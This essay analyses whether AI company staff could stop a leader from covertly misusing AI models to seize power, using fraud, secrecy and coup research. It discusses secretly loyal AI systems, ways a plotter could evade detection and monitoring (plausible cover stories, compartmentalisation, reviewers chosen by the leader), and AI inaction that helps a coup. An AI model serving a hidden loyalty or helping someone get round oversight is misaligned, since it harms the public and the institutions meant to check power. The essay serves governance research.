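Needing many people is not a reliable safeguard against misuse, though it should make misuse much harder. In the fake-accounts scandal at Wells Fargo, an American bank with about 265,000 employees, staff opened millions of accounts and other products that customers had not asked for, sometimes by forging signatures. By September 2016, when regulators announced fines of $185 million, the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over it. In a 2020 settlement, the bank accepted that the misconduct had run from 2002 to 2016.

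Managers had set sales targets that many branch workers could not meet honestly, and workers who missed them feared for their jobs. This pressure applied in every branch, and each worker could open a false account alone and see it as a small matter, so 5,300 people could take part without anyone recruiting them into a conspiracy. The earlier calculations assumed that people decide independently, so they don't apply when thousands of people have the same reason to take part.

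The many people involved did not keep the scheme secret, but exposure did not stop it quickly. Some employees complained internally, and several said they had lost their jobs for it despite laws meant to protect them. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure and the false accounts in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. Regulators announced their fines almost three years after the newspaper's report.

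The bank's misconduct consisted of many separate acts, so it could continue if any particular worker refused. A covert seizure of power that needed 600 people to do connected parts of one job would be more fragile. The workers were also protecting their pay by doing something that many of them probably regarded as petty, so the case does not show that thousands of people would join a coup. It does show that an organisation can do serious wrong with the help of thousands of its own staff, and that a rule requiring many participants offers little protection if the leader controls all their incentives.

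### How many people take part in a fraud

Six well-known cases can't show what is typical. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys investigators about frauds that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each investigator described the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025 in which they had finished the investigation and were reasonably sure who was responsible.

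| People who took part | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

One or two people were enough to commit the fraud in 69% of cases. Larger groups took more money, which ACFE attributes partly to their greater ability to get past controls when they work together. That fits the logic of separation of duties, which limits the harm a lone employee can do. But nearly a third of the cases involved at least three people, which suggests that people can still carry out larger schemes despite such rules. Vendors and customers also took part in some schemes.

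Seniority made a bigger difference to the losses than the number of people involved. Owners and executives were responsible for about 16% of the cases and caused a median loss of $475,000, more than nine times the figure for ordinary employees. Their organisations took no internal action against 12% of them, compared with 2% of employees. Investigators attributed more than half of all the frauds to missing controls or to someone overriding existing ones. These findings support the concern that controls are weakest for the people with the most authority, although they do not measure how often leaders recruit subordinates.

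The figures on detection support the staff-leverage argument more strongly. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common source. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds. That probably makes them the most important single source of detection, though about three quarters of the cases came to light in some other way. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was detected. The median was six months for frauds that surveillance or monitoring uncovered, and 24 months for those that the police brought to the organisation's attention.

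An AI company differs from most of the organisations in the survey. Banks and other financial firms accounted for 439 of the cases. Among perpetrators whose department the investigators identified, only 74 worked in information technology and 15 in research and development. The losses were also mostly money or goods, which an auditor can count, whereas an executive who uses a model privately may cause no discrepancy in the accounts.

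### Who exposes corporate fraud, and how much stays hidden

The fraud examiners mostly study people who cheat their employer. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied companies that cheat their investors, which usually involves senior managers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed about 13%. Employees were again important, but they exposed far fewer than half of the frauds.

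That study could include only detected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated the rest by using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm, after the Enron scandal. Its clients all had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny than other companies. If those clients were no more prone to fraud than similar companies, any extra frauds found among them would normally have stayed hidden.

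Suppose investigators find fraud at 3% of ordinary companies but at 9% of comparable companies under intense scrutiny. Then at most a third of frauds normally come to light, and the share is lower if the scrutiny missed some. Dyck and colleagues also found that one third of frauds come to light. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, they estimated that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

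The numbers depend on the method. A 2014 draft of the same study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated that one quarter of frauds are detected and that one in seven companies engage in fraud. The published paper put detection somewhat higher and the share of companies lower, but both versions imply that most corporate fraud goes undetected. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that earlier research put the share of companies involved between 10% and 18%.

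Large listed companies have auditors, regulators, journalists and short sellers looking for fraud, and thousands of employees who might report it. If two thirds of frauds still escape notice, the claim that a leader could not hide a serious misuse from the staff may be too strong, and a leader who expects to be caught may be overestimating the risk.

### What the cases can't count

Undetected frauds may also involve different numbers of people than detected ones. A lone fraudster has no accomplice who might confess, so investigators probably find a smaller share of one-person frauds than of group frauds. If they find a quarter of one-person frauds and half of the others, then one-person frauds, which make up 51% of ACFE's sample, would be about 68% of all frauds. ACFE also asked investigators for their largest case, and larger frauds tend to involve more people, which would also make groups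 look more common than they are. But an investigator may identify one culprit and miss the accomplices, which would make groups look rarer, so the true average number of people per fraud can't be determined from these data.

Seizing political power is also a far larger undertaking than any of the frauds here. Bankman-Fried needed money moved between two firms he controlled, and the Saudi recruiters needed somebody to look up records. Someone who wanted to rule a country would eventually need officials, courts and armed forces to obey, or some way of doing without them. The few people needed inside a company might therefore be only the first of many whose cooperation is required, unless AI systems could do the rest of the work.

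Higher stakes would probably change people's behaviour too. An engineer who keeps quiet about emissions fraud might well report a plan to overthrow the government. Others might be more afraid to speak up, or more tempted by what a successful leader could offer them. We cannot tell from past frauds which effect would be stronger.

Covert misuse of AI also would not necessarily leave the kind of evidence that exposed these schemes. FTX owed its customers money it did not have, and they found out when they asked for it back. Researchers could drive a Volkswagen on a public road and measure its exhaust. A chief executive's private conversations with a powerful model would leave only usage records, if the company kept them.

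## Unknowing help, silence, and what happens after discovery

Most plans would leave more than usage records behind, because at some point they would involve other people. Those people can cooperate to different degrees. An administrator gives knowing help if she opens an account for a chief executive knowing that he means to use it to seize power. If she believes the account is for an internal test, she gives *unknowing help*, a contribution by someone who does not know what it is for. *Acquiescence* means not helping, but not resisting or reporting, as when a colleague notices the new account, thinks it odd and goes back to work.

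People can move between these positions. The administrator may only half believe the reason she hears, or she may learn the truth a month later and have to decide whether to report something she took part in. Her first-hand evidence would then make her a dangerous witness against the leader, but she may also fear blame.

### Work that few people understand

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed about 125,000 people at its height. Very few of them knew what they were making. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, *Life* magazine estimated that a few dozen people in the United States had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women turned knobs on panels to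 keep needles within a certain range. They were enriching uranium, and most of them found out from the news in August 1945.

The rule slowed the work down. Richard Feynman, a physicist who supervised a group of technicians doing calculations at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled that the army had not told them what the numbers were for. After he got permission to explain, they solved nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, also wanted his scientists to discuss the whole problem freely. The people who designed the bomb therefore knew what it was, while most of those who made its material did not.

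Dividing work this way seems to suit research much less well than tasks that somebody can specify in advance, such as opening an account or assigning computing power at an AI company. Giving a model a secret loyalty is closer to research, and the people doing it would probably have to understand what they were trying to achieve.

The Manhattan Project also had advantages that a chief executive would lack. It was lawful, the country was at war, and workers had a patriotic reason not to ask questions. Even so, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, passed information to the Soviet Union, although the American public heard nothing. A secret can leak to some people and still be kept from others, and a leader cares most about keeping it from those who could stop the plan.

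AI companies divide information too, for ordinary commercial reasons. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI confined knowledge of some sensitive projects to staff inside a "tent". While the company was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that his company limited who knew about its most valuable training techniques.

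Neither account suggests that anyone was hiding wrongdoing, and a company that let every employee see its best ideas would soon lose those ideas to competitors. But staff who are used to these rules expect colleagues to withhold the purpose of their work. An engineer who gets an unexplained request from a restricted project therefore has less reason to find it suspicious than she would at a company where people discuss their work openly.

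### What a plausible reason does to the numbers

With 5% of people willing and 10% of refusers reporting, the recruitment formula gave a leader a 34% chance of finding one knowing helper and a 4% chance of finding three. Now suppose that the leader gives a plausible reason, and 80% of people agree. With the same reporting rate, the chance of finding one helper is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 98%

and the chance of finding three is about 93%. The leader could even make 30 such requests in a row and still have a 48% chance that all 30 would succeed before anyone reported one. On these assumptions, 30 people who don't know the plan are much easier to recruit than three who do.

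Encouraging people to report also helps less when they don't know what they are helping with. A reporting rate of 50% made three knowing helpers almost impossible to find, but it only lowers the chance of finding three unknowing ones from 93% to 70%. Most people in this case never refuse, so they never have to decide whether to report.

Both the 80% and the 5% are invented, and the calculation leaves out what happens after people agree. Thirty helpers who each know a small piece may compare notes, and a reason that sounds plausible to one may sound absurd to another who knows the system better. Each additional request is another chance for the leader's stories to contradict each other. Still, the calculation is some reason for a two-person rule to specify what the second person has to know, because someone who approves a request without being able to check its purpose provides very little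 resistance.

### Witnesses the leader did not choose

A leader who needs help from only two people still needs everyone else not to notice, or not to act on what they notice. This is a serious obstacle because leaders can choose whom to ask for help, but not who happens to look at a log, overhear a conversation or wonder why a project is using so many chips. They also can't bribe a witness they don't know about.

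Suppose that each of the 980 employees without special access in the invented company has a 0.1% chance per year of noticing a misuse and reporting it to someone who can stop it. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is

1 − 0.999⁹⁸⁰ ≈ 62%

The plan doesn't need any of these people, but together they would probably end it. Employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds in the fraud examiners' survey, which gives this argument some support. But it depends on how many people can see something relevant. If restricted projects reduce that number from 980 to 50, the chance that they would end the plan falls to 5%.

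David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to estimate from real cases how quickly secrets come out. The model in his *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* is the one used earlier for helpers who talk, with time added. The chance that a leak has exposed the conspiracy after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

As before, N is the number of conspirators and p is each one's chance of giving the secret away, here within a year. To estimate p, he took three exposed conspiracies and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was.

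| Conspiracy | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these rates, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% risk of exposure. Grimes used that rate to be generous to conspiracy theories, and he still found that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would almost certainly have been exposed within four years.

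His formula gives a very different result for a small group. If all 20 people with special access in the invented company knew about a misuse, the chance of a leak within two years would be less than 0.02% at his lowest estimated rate and about 1% at his highest. The rate of 1% per person per year used in earlier examples is about 40 times his highest estimate.

Critics found problems with both the mathematics and the estimates. Little Atoms, an online magazine, published an early objection to the mathematics and reported that several statisticians agreed. In the original paper, the chance that a secret had come out could fall as conspirators died, even though a secret that is out cannot become hidden again. A few weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the general formula. The version above holds only if the number of conspirators stays constant.

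The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raised deeper objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He pointed out that three exposed conspiracies can't show how many remain hidden, so the estimates of p could be too high. The headcounts could also make the estimates far too low. The figure of 30,000 people in the PRISM case was the agency's entire staff. Grimes acknowledged that far fewer would have known about the programme, and deliberately chose the high figure to keep p small. If only 300 knew, the estimate of p would be about 100 times higher.

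The Manhattan Project shows how much the estimate depends on who counts as keeping the secret. If all 125,000 workers count as keeping it for three years, Grimes's formula with his lowest rate gives a 70% chance of exposure. If only the thousand or so who knew the work involved atoms count, it gives about 1%. The formula doesn't specify which group to count, and a plan that relies on unknowing help may involve far more people than know about it.

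Hagen also discussed an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed Grimes's three conspiracies were not conspirators. Edward Snowden discovered the surveillance programmes as a contractor. Peter Buxtun worked for the health service that ran the Tuskegee study, and Frederic Whitehurst reported fraud in the FBI laboratory that he had not taken part in. Hagen thought Dentith went a little too far, since all three were insiders at the institutions. But their cases fit the argument about witnesses better than they fit Grimes's model, because none of the conspiracies needed the help of the person who exposed it.

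These cases are less encouraging about how quickly insiders can expose wrongdoing. Buxtun's managers did not take his worries seriously, and he eventually went to the press. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997. Hagen adds, following the philosopher David Coady, that many conspiracies need only imperfect secrecy for a limited time. A covert seizure of power is one of these. The leader may have enough secrecy if people hear rumours of the plan but don't believe them.

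### What the law protects

Witnesses are more likely to speak if they won't lose their jobs or savings for it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that they got little protection from ordinary whistleblower laws, which cover reports of illegal acts, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

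California was the first of the three jurisdictions considered here to respond with a law specifically for AI developers. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects all of a developer's employees when they report violations of it. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, they may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate, but journalists are not listed.

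These limits matter a great deal for covert misuse. The infrastructure administrators most likely to see a chief executive's unusual access may not be responsible for safety incidents, and so may not be protected. Contractors are not protected either, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The risk must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A leader who privately used a model to outmanoeuvre the board would probably not cause such harm, and an attempt to seize a government might not cause it until the attempt was nearly complete.

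One provision addresses the problem of reports reaching the leader. A company must give its officers and directors quarterly summaries of what employees have disclosed, but Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that it must not send them to anyone the report implicates. This could work well if the employee names the chief executive, but badly if she suspects only a colleague who was acting on the chief executive's orders.

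Lawyers also disagree about what an employee could win in court. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, says employees who suffer retaliation can claim damages for any harm. Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts long and expensive litigation over what relief is available. An employee has to decide whether to speak before any court settles the question.

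The main federal proposal is broader but is not yet law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. That wording could cover reports of a covert seizure of power, if the employee reasonably believed one was under way. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

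Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no financial reward for reporting, unlike the federal programme for securities fraud. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it was unclear what form the party's AI legislation would take.

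A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Depending on the final wording, employees might gain a federal protection but lose part of California's.

EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation since 2 August 2026. The protection covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, although some member states may be slow to put it into practice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU's AI Office also runs a channel that accepts anonymous reports. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it too, so a director who suspected a chief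 executive could report without going through the company. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and an executive who asks a model for private advice may not be committing one.

All of these laws help people who already suspect something but are afraid to say so. They don't help an administrator recognize misuse if she believed the reason she was given, and they give a colleague little reason to speak up if he is staying silent out of loyalty or because he thinks the leader is right.

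### Preparing, acting and holding on

Secrecy matters most in the first phase of a seizure of power, when the leader is still gathering access and help. In the second phase, the leader acts, and at least some other people can see it. In the third, the leader has to hold on to power while people who know what has happened try to undo it. The leader needs a different set of people in each phase, and may have enough for one but not for the next.

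Research on military coups suggests that the second phase needs very few active participants. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, argued in *Coup d'État* (1968) that plotters take over from within, by gaining control of a small but critical part of the state and using it to cut the government off from the rest. They need active help from a few units, while the others only have to stay out of the way until the outcome is settled. Luttwak thought that this could succeed only where a small part of the population took part in politics, which is one reason coups are rare in established democracies.

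The political scientist Naunihal Singh explained in *Seizing Power* why the other units stand aside. He based much of the book on interviews with people who took part in or witnessed coups in Ghana. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh argues that soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. They therefore try to join whichever side they expect the others to join, so a coup that everyone believes has already won probably has.

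A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability q. If he resists and it succeeds, he suffers a penalty B, and if he stands aside and it fails, he suffers a smaller penalty A. He should resist only if

(1 − q) × A > q × B

If B is four times as large as A, he will stand aside as soon as he thinks the coup has more than a 20% chance of succeeding. He may support the government, and so may everyone around him, but none of them can safely find out what the others think. On AXRP, Davidson used Singh's theory to explain how a tenth of an army could defeat a government that most of the other soldiers preferred.

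Singh found that coup attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded most often, and those led from the lowest ranks least often. He argues that senior officers are better placed to make everyone believe the army is behind them. An otherwise admiring review in Australian Outlook objected that senior officers may succeed because they command more force. Under either explanation, the chief executive of an AI company would have a better chance than a junior engineer who attempted the same thing. The chief executive can address all the staff at once and may have far more access.

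*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents a model in which the number of people involved contributes nothing by itself. Arms, command and closeness to the centre of power determine the outcome, so a large crowd cannot substitute for a small group in the right positions. About half of all coup attempts succeed. Capozza explains this by arguing that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk, so the success rate reflects how much risk they accept and is little guide to how secure governments are. If that is right, a government or company could have strong protections and still see half of the rare attempts against it succeed.

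Soldiers in a coup may fear for their lives, while most employees of an AI company could resign and find another job within weeks. Employees have much less to lose, so they should be harder to intimidate. But, like soldiers, they could misjudge each other's views. If a chief executive announced that the board and the security team supported an emergency measure, an employee with doubts might wrongly assume that nearly everyone else had accepted it. OpenAI's staff avoided this in 2023 because their letter let each of them see how many others had signed.

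AI systems might acquiesce too. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of a country's military AI systems to be secretly loyal, if designers had built the other 90% to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Their inaction would have the same effect as soldiers staying in their barracks, even though it looks cautious when a system can't identify the legitimate government.

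### The supporters a ruler has to keep

People can still refuse to cooperate after a group takes control. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it eventually returned power to a more democratic one. The soldiers could not run the country when so many people refused to go along.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed a formal theory of this third phase in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They called the people who have some say in choosing a leader the *selectorate*, and the part of it whose support the leader needs the *winning coalition*. The coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, or a few generals, officials and relatives in a dictatorship.

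Suppose a ruler needs 100 supporters and can draw them from a selectorate of 10,000. A supporter who helps a rival to power has no guarantee of a place in the rival's coalition. If the rival fills it at random, the supporter's chance of a place is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Supporters therefore have good reason to stay loyal even to a ruler who treats them badly. If the selectorate contained only 200 people, the chance would be 50%, and the ruler would have to give supporters much more to keep them.

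The size of the coalition also affects how a ruler spends money. A ruler with $100 million to share can give 100 supporters $1 million each, but 100,000 supporters only $1,000 each. With a large coalition, it makes more sense to spend the money on things that benefit everyone, such as roads or courts. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the book's statistical evidence disappeared once they corrected how it controlled for democracy. The theory may still be right about why supporters stay loyal, but its strongest empirical claims are in doubt.

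Advanced AI could also reduce the number of supporters needed in this phase. Forethought warns that a new ruler could replace striking workers with AI systems, which would make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and could eventually replace even the allies who helped in the coup. An ally who understood this would have reason to refuse at the start, since the leader would have little reason to keep promises once the ally was no longer useful. That might make it harder to recruit knowing helpers, but it would not affect people who didn't know what they were helping with.

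Those systems would have to do physical as well as intellectual work to replace everyone. Until a leader has such systems, holding on to power will still require many people.

### Discovery while the company still needs people

Suppose that employees discover a misuse before the leader has systems that can replace them. The other 980 people in the invented company then know what they would be supporting, and a strike by 401 of the 1,000 employees would be enough to stop the company. Secrecy had postponed this problem. Unless the leader can finish quickly with what is already in place, the misuse now depends on the cooperation needed to run the company.

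People outside the company would also have to keep cooperating. Many AI companies rent computing power from cloud providers, which could stop the models at once by closing the companies' accounts. A company that owned its data centres would still need electricity, repairs and new chips. Customers could cancel their contracts, but the fall in sales might take months to stop the models.

Government officials can quickly take a leading AI company's products off the market. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Lau and colleagues report that the Department of Commerce rescinded the controls at the end of the month, after members of Congress had demanded to know their legal basis. That legal basis was in dispute, and the case did not involve an attempt by Anthropic to seize power.

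Officials can also protect a leader. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, during a scandal over his private life that had raised national security concerns. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied its members directly. That case did not involve a seizure of power either, but it suggests that exposure alone may not remove someone the government wants to keep. If the misuse served the head of state, the officials best able to stop it would be working for someone who benefited from it.

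The timing of discovery therefore matters as much as the number of people who object. If a leader has only gained private use of a model, colleagues can close the account, and the board can investigate while the company carries on. If a disloyal model is already running in government offices, somebody has to find every copy and replace it, possibly with help from the same company. If the leader has moved a copy to computers that no one else controls, a walkout would deprive the leader of the next model but not the current one.

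## Does the staff-leverage argument confuse the two requirements?

The staff-leverage argument depends on whether stopping the company would also stop its leader. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The leaders of an AI company need their staff.
2. If the leaders tried to seize power, the staff would stop cooperating.
3. If the staff stopped cooperating, the attempt would fail.
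4. So the leaders have good reason not to try.

This argument is a reconstruction. None of the main writers on AI-enabled coups, or the people who have questioned them, seems to have made all of it, though several have made parts.

### Who comes closest to making it

Rob Wiblin raised a similar objection for Tom Davidson to answer on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said a plotter might have a handful of willing people, but some could get cold feet and expose the rest, so the plotter might be "too nervous" to begin. This objection is about accomplices exposing the plot, not employees stopping work. Davidson agreed that it is hard to coordinate many people around something evil. But he said coup plotters had sometimes managed it by starting with small steps and building trust, and that someone with enough access to AI might not need any co-conspirators.

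Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, said that if a company told all its employees it was staging a coup and asked them to keep quiet, "people would hear about that". Davidson agreed that this would backfire. They are surely right, but a leader with a secret plan would have no reason to tell everyone.

When Forethought posted a summary of its report on two online forums, readers questioned it, but none of their objections relied on employees refusing to work. One reader was "equally scared of hackers taking over as leaders". Others debated whether a takeover by people would be as bad as one by AI, or asked why companies train models without guardrails at all.

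Davidson gave employees more credit than these readers did. He told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people were involved in developing a model like GPT-5, and that they might notice and report an attempt to make it serve a small group. When Wiblin asked for the best reasons not to worry, Davidson said power is widely distributed today, including inside AI companies, where most employees don't want a few colleagues to gain complete control. He expected people to see the danger coming and press for safeguards. He therefore thought a small group probably would not seize control of the United States, though he wasn't confident enough to put the chance below 1%.

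His argument is better than the reconstructed one, because employees can press for safeguards without first having to discover a plot.

### Two meanings of "need"

Leaders need their staff to run the company. The invented company can't run without 600 of its 1,000 employees. But a walkout can directly defeat a misuse only if the leader needs those employees for the misuse. If any two of 20 administrators can carry it out, the leader doesn't need the other 980 people for it. "Leaders need their staff to run the company" and "leaders need their staff to misuse its models" both shorten to "leaders need their staff", so it is easy to accept the first and then reason from the second, a mistake philosophers call equivocation.

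The arms industry shows that misusing a company's products can take far more cooperation than running the company. Filan asked whether a weapons manufacturer had ever used its own fighter planes to stage a coup, and Davidson knew of no example. He suggested two reasons. A manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons, but soldiers get their training from the armed forces and are strongly committed to the rule of law. Several competing suppliers would also have to work together.

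Neither reason involves factory workers going on strike. A manufacturer may need thousands of people to build its planes, but on Davidson's account the main obstacle is that it would also need pilots who work for somebody else. That obstacle would disappear if the planes flew themselves and obeyed the manufacturer, even if the factory employed just as many people.

The staff-leverage argument can be repaired by adding the premise that the attempt at misuse would fail if the company stopped operating. Staff would then have leverage even if the leader didn't need them for the misuse itself, because the misuse would depend on a working company and the company depends on its staff.

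This added premise is true of some plans. If a leader wanted to control a country's armed forces through secretly loyal AI, the company would probably have to keep working for years. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that an army would use hundreds of specialised AI systems, not copies of one general model, and that the plotters would have to make sure they could ultimately control all of them, which he thought might be impossible. But a leader who wants a month of private advice from an existing model only needs some of the computers to stay on for that long.

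### Whether staff would recognise a seizure of power

Staff can refuse to cooperate with a seizure of power only if they learn of it, recognise what it is, and act before it is hard to reverse. Secrecy makes them less likely to learn of the seizure in time, but they may also fail to recognise a step towards one even when they see it.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will obey orders that are unethical but legal, including some that could later help with a coup. The engineers know about the decision and have objected to it, but few people would resign over how obedient a product should be.

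Davidson expects a real seizure of power to develop through steps like this. He told 80,000 Hours that the most likely culprit is someone who already has a lot of power, keeps looking for ways to get more, and considers an outright seizure only very late, perhaps after an AI adviser suggests a plan that looks safe. If he is right, employees waiting for a clear attempt might see only a series of decisions, each with a respectable explanation.

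A head of state could be even more open about it. On AXRP, Davidson said that a president who made government AI systems loyal to himself would not have to worry about getting caught, because he would do it openly and claim a legitimate reason. Employees of the company that supplied those systems would know what he was doing, and whether they stopped work would depend on whether they accepted his reason.

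### Can a leader do without the people who build the next model?

A defender of the argument could say that seizing power takes the best model in the world, and that a company needs the continued work of many people to keep its model the best. If they walked out, rivals would catch up and the company would lose the advantage that made the attempt possible. This defense has some support from Forethought's analysis, in which a coup is most likely when one group has much stronger AI than everyone else.

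But a walkout can't undo work that staff have already done, so the company would keep its lead until rivals caught up. Losing the lead can defeat the leader's plan only if the plan takes longer than that. Suppose rivals would need nine months to match the company's best model if the company stood still. They would catch up six months after a three-month plan had finished, but halfway through an 18-month plan.

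Leads over rivals may become longer or more valuable. Forethought thinks a government could create a project with a lead of many years by merging its country's AI projects. It also thinks a delay of a few months could mean an enormous gap in ability once AI systems speed up their own development. But faster progress could help rivals whose staff are still working to overtake a company that has stopped.

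The most capable model may also be one that only the company has. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that an unreleased model, more powerful than its Astra model, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Nothing suggests that anyone misused it, but the company would still have had the model if all its researchers had resigned then.

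A leader might also need only a small part of the company's computing power. Davidson estimated on 80,000 Hours that once AI systems match the best human experts, 1% of the computing power used to develop them could do the work of a million capable people. A walkout that disabled 95% of the company's chips would leave five times that much. The leader would still depend on a few technicians to keep the remaining chips running, which could be a serious weakness in a long plan.

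The defence therefore works against slow plans, but not against a quick misuse of a model that already exists.

### Would the threat of a walkout be enough?

The prospect of a walkout can deter misuse, because a leader who expects staff to leave if the plan is discovered may decide that the plan isn't worth the risk.

Suppose that d is the chance that staff discover the plan in time, and w is the chance that their refusal to work then defeats it. The plan fails in this way with probability d × w. If the leader would gain G from success and lose C from failure, it is worth starting only if

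(1 − dw) × G > dw × C

Suppose that failure would be three times as bad for the leader as success would be good. The leader should hold back if the chance of failure is above 25%. If d is 40% and w is 80%, the chance of failure is 32%, which is enough to deter the leader. If d is only 20%, the chance of failure can't exceed 20%, even if a walkout would certainly defeat the plan. Staff can't deter a leader who is confident enough of staying hidden, no matter how determined they are.

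The formula leaves out other ways to fail, such as arrest, which would make the leader more cautious. The leader's decision also depends on what the leader believes the staff would do, not on what they would really do. A chief executive whose employees once threatened to resign in support of him might expect them to back him again.

Davidson agrees that poor odds can discourage people. He told 80,000 Hours that people might not think of seizing power partly because they could not possibly succeed, and merely considering it might give them away. On AXRP, he imagined a company leader deciding whether to give a model a secret loyalty, and thought that for much of the period of rapid AI progress the answer might be "seems like you might get caught". He was thinking mainly of records and tests that could expose the plan, so this supports a high d better than a high w.

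Deterrence also works best on someone who considers the whole plan before starting. A leader who gains power in small steps weighs the benefit of each step against only that step's risk, which may be tiny. By the time the leader considers the last step, the company may no longer depend on the people who would have walked out.

### Can a company choose and watch the few people who matter?

It is easier to check the backgrounds of 20 people than of 1,000, and to notice if one of them behaves strangely. Misuse that needs only a few people might therefore be less worrying than it sounds, if the company chooses those people carefully and monitors them.

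But a chief executive who appoints all 20 administrators can select for integrity or for personal loyalty, and colleagues may not be able to tell which. Monitoring can also help conspirators. Wiblin suggested on 80,000 Hours that a small group could agree to let an AI system watch them all for signs of betrayal. Davidson agreed and added that people who controlled new technology for establishing trust might share it only with their allies. Both were speculating, but if they are right, AI could make a small conspiracy more stable than past ones.

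The company therefore has to choose and watch these people through a process the leader doesn't control. Davidson wants AI systems to monitor how employees use models and pass suspicious requests to human reviewers, with the same restrictions for everyone, however senior. Wiblin objected that a leader already considering seizing power would undermine the controls from the start, so only companies that were never going to do anything bad would have them.

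Davidson was more optimistic. He said that when a company first introduces such controls, its leaders probably have no plan to seize power, and that the controls are obviously useful against spies and other insiders. He hoped the controls would later become legal requirements. This approach could work well against leaders who become tempted later, but less well against a leader who is already tempted and chooses the reviewers.

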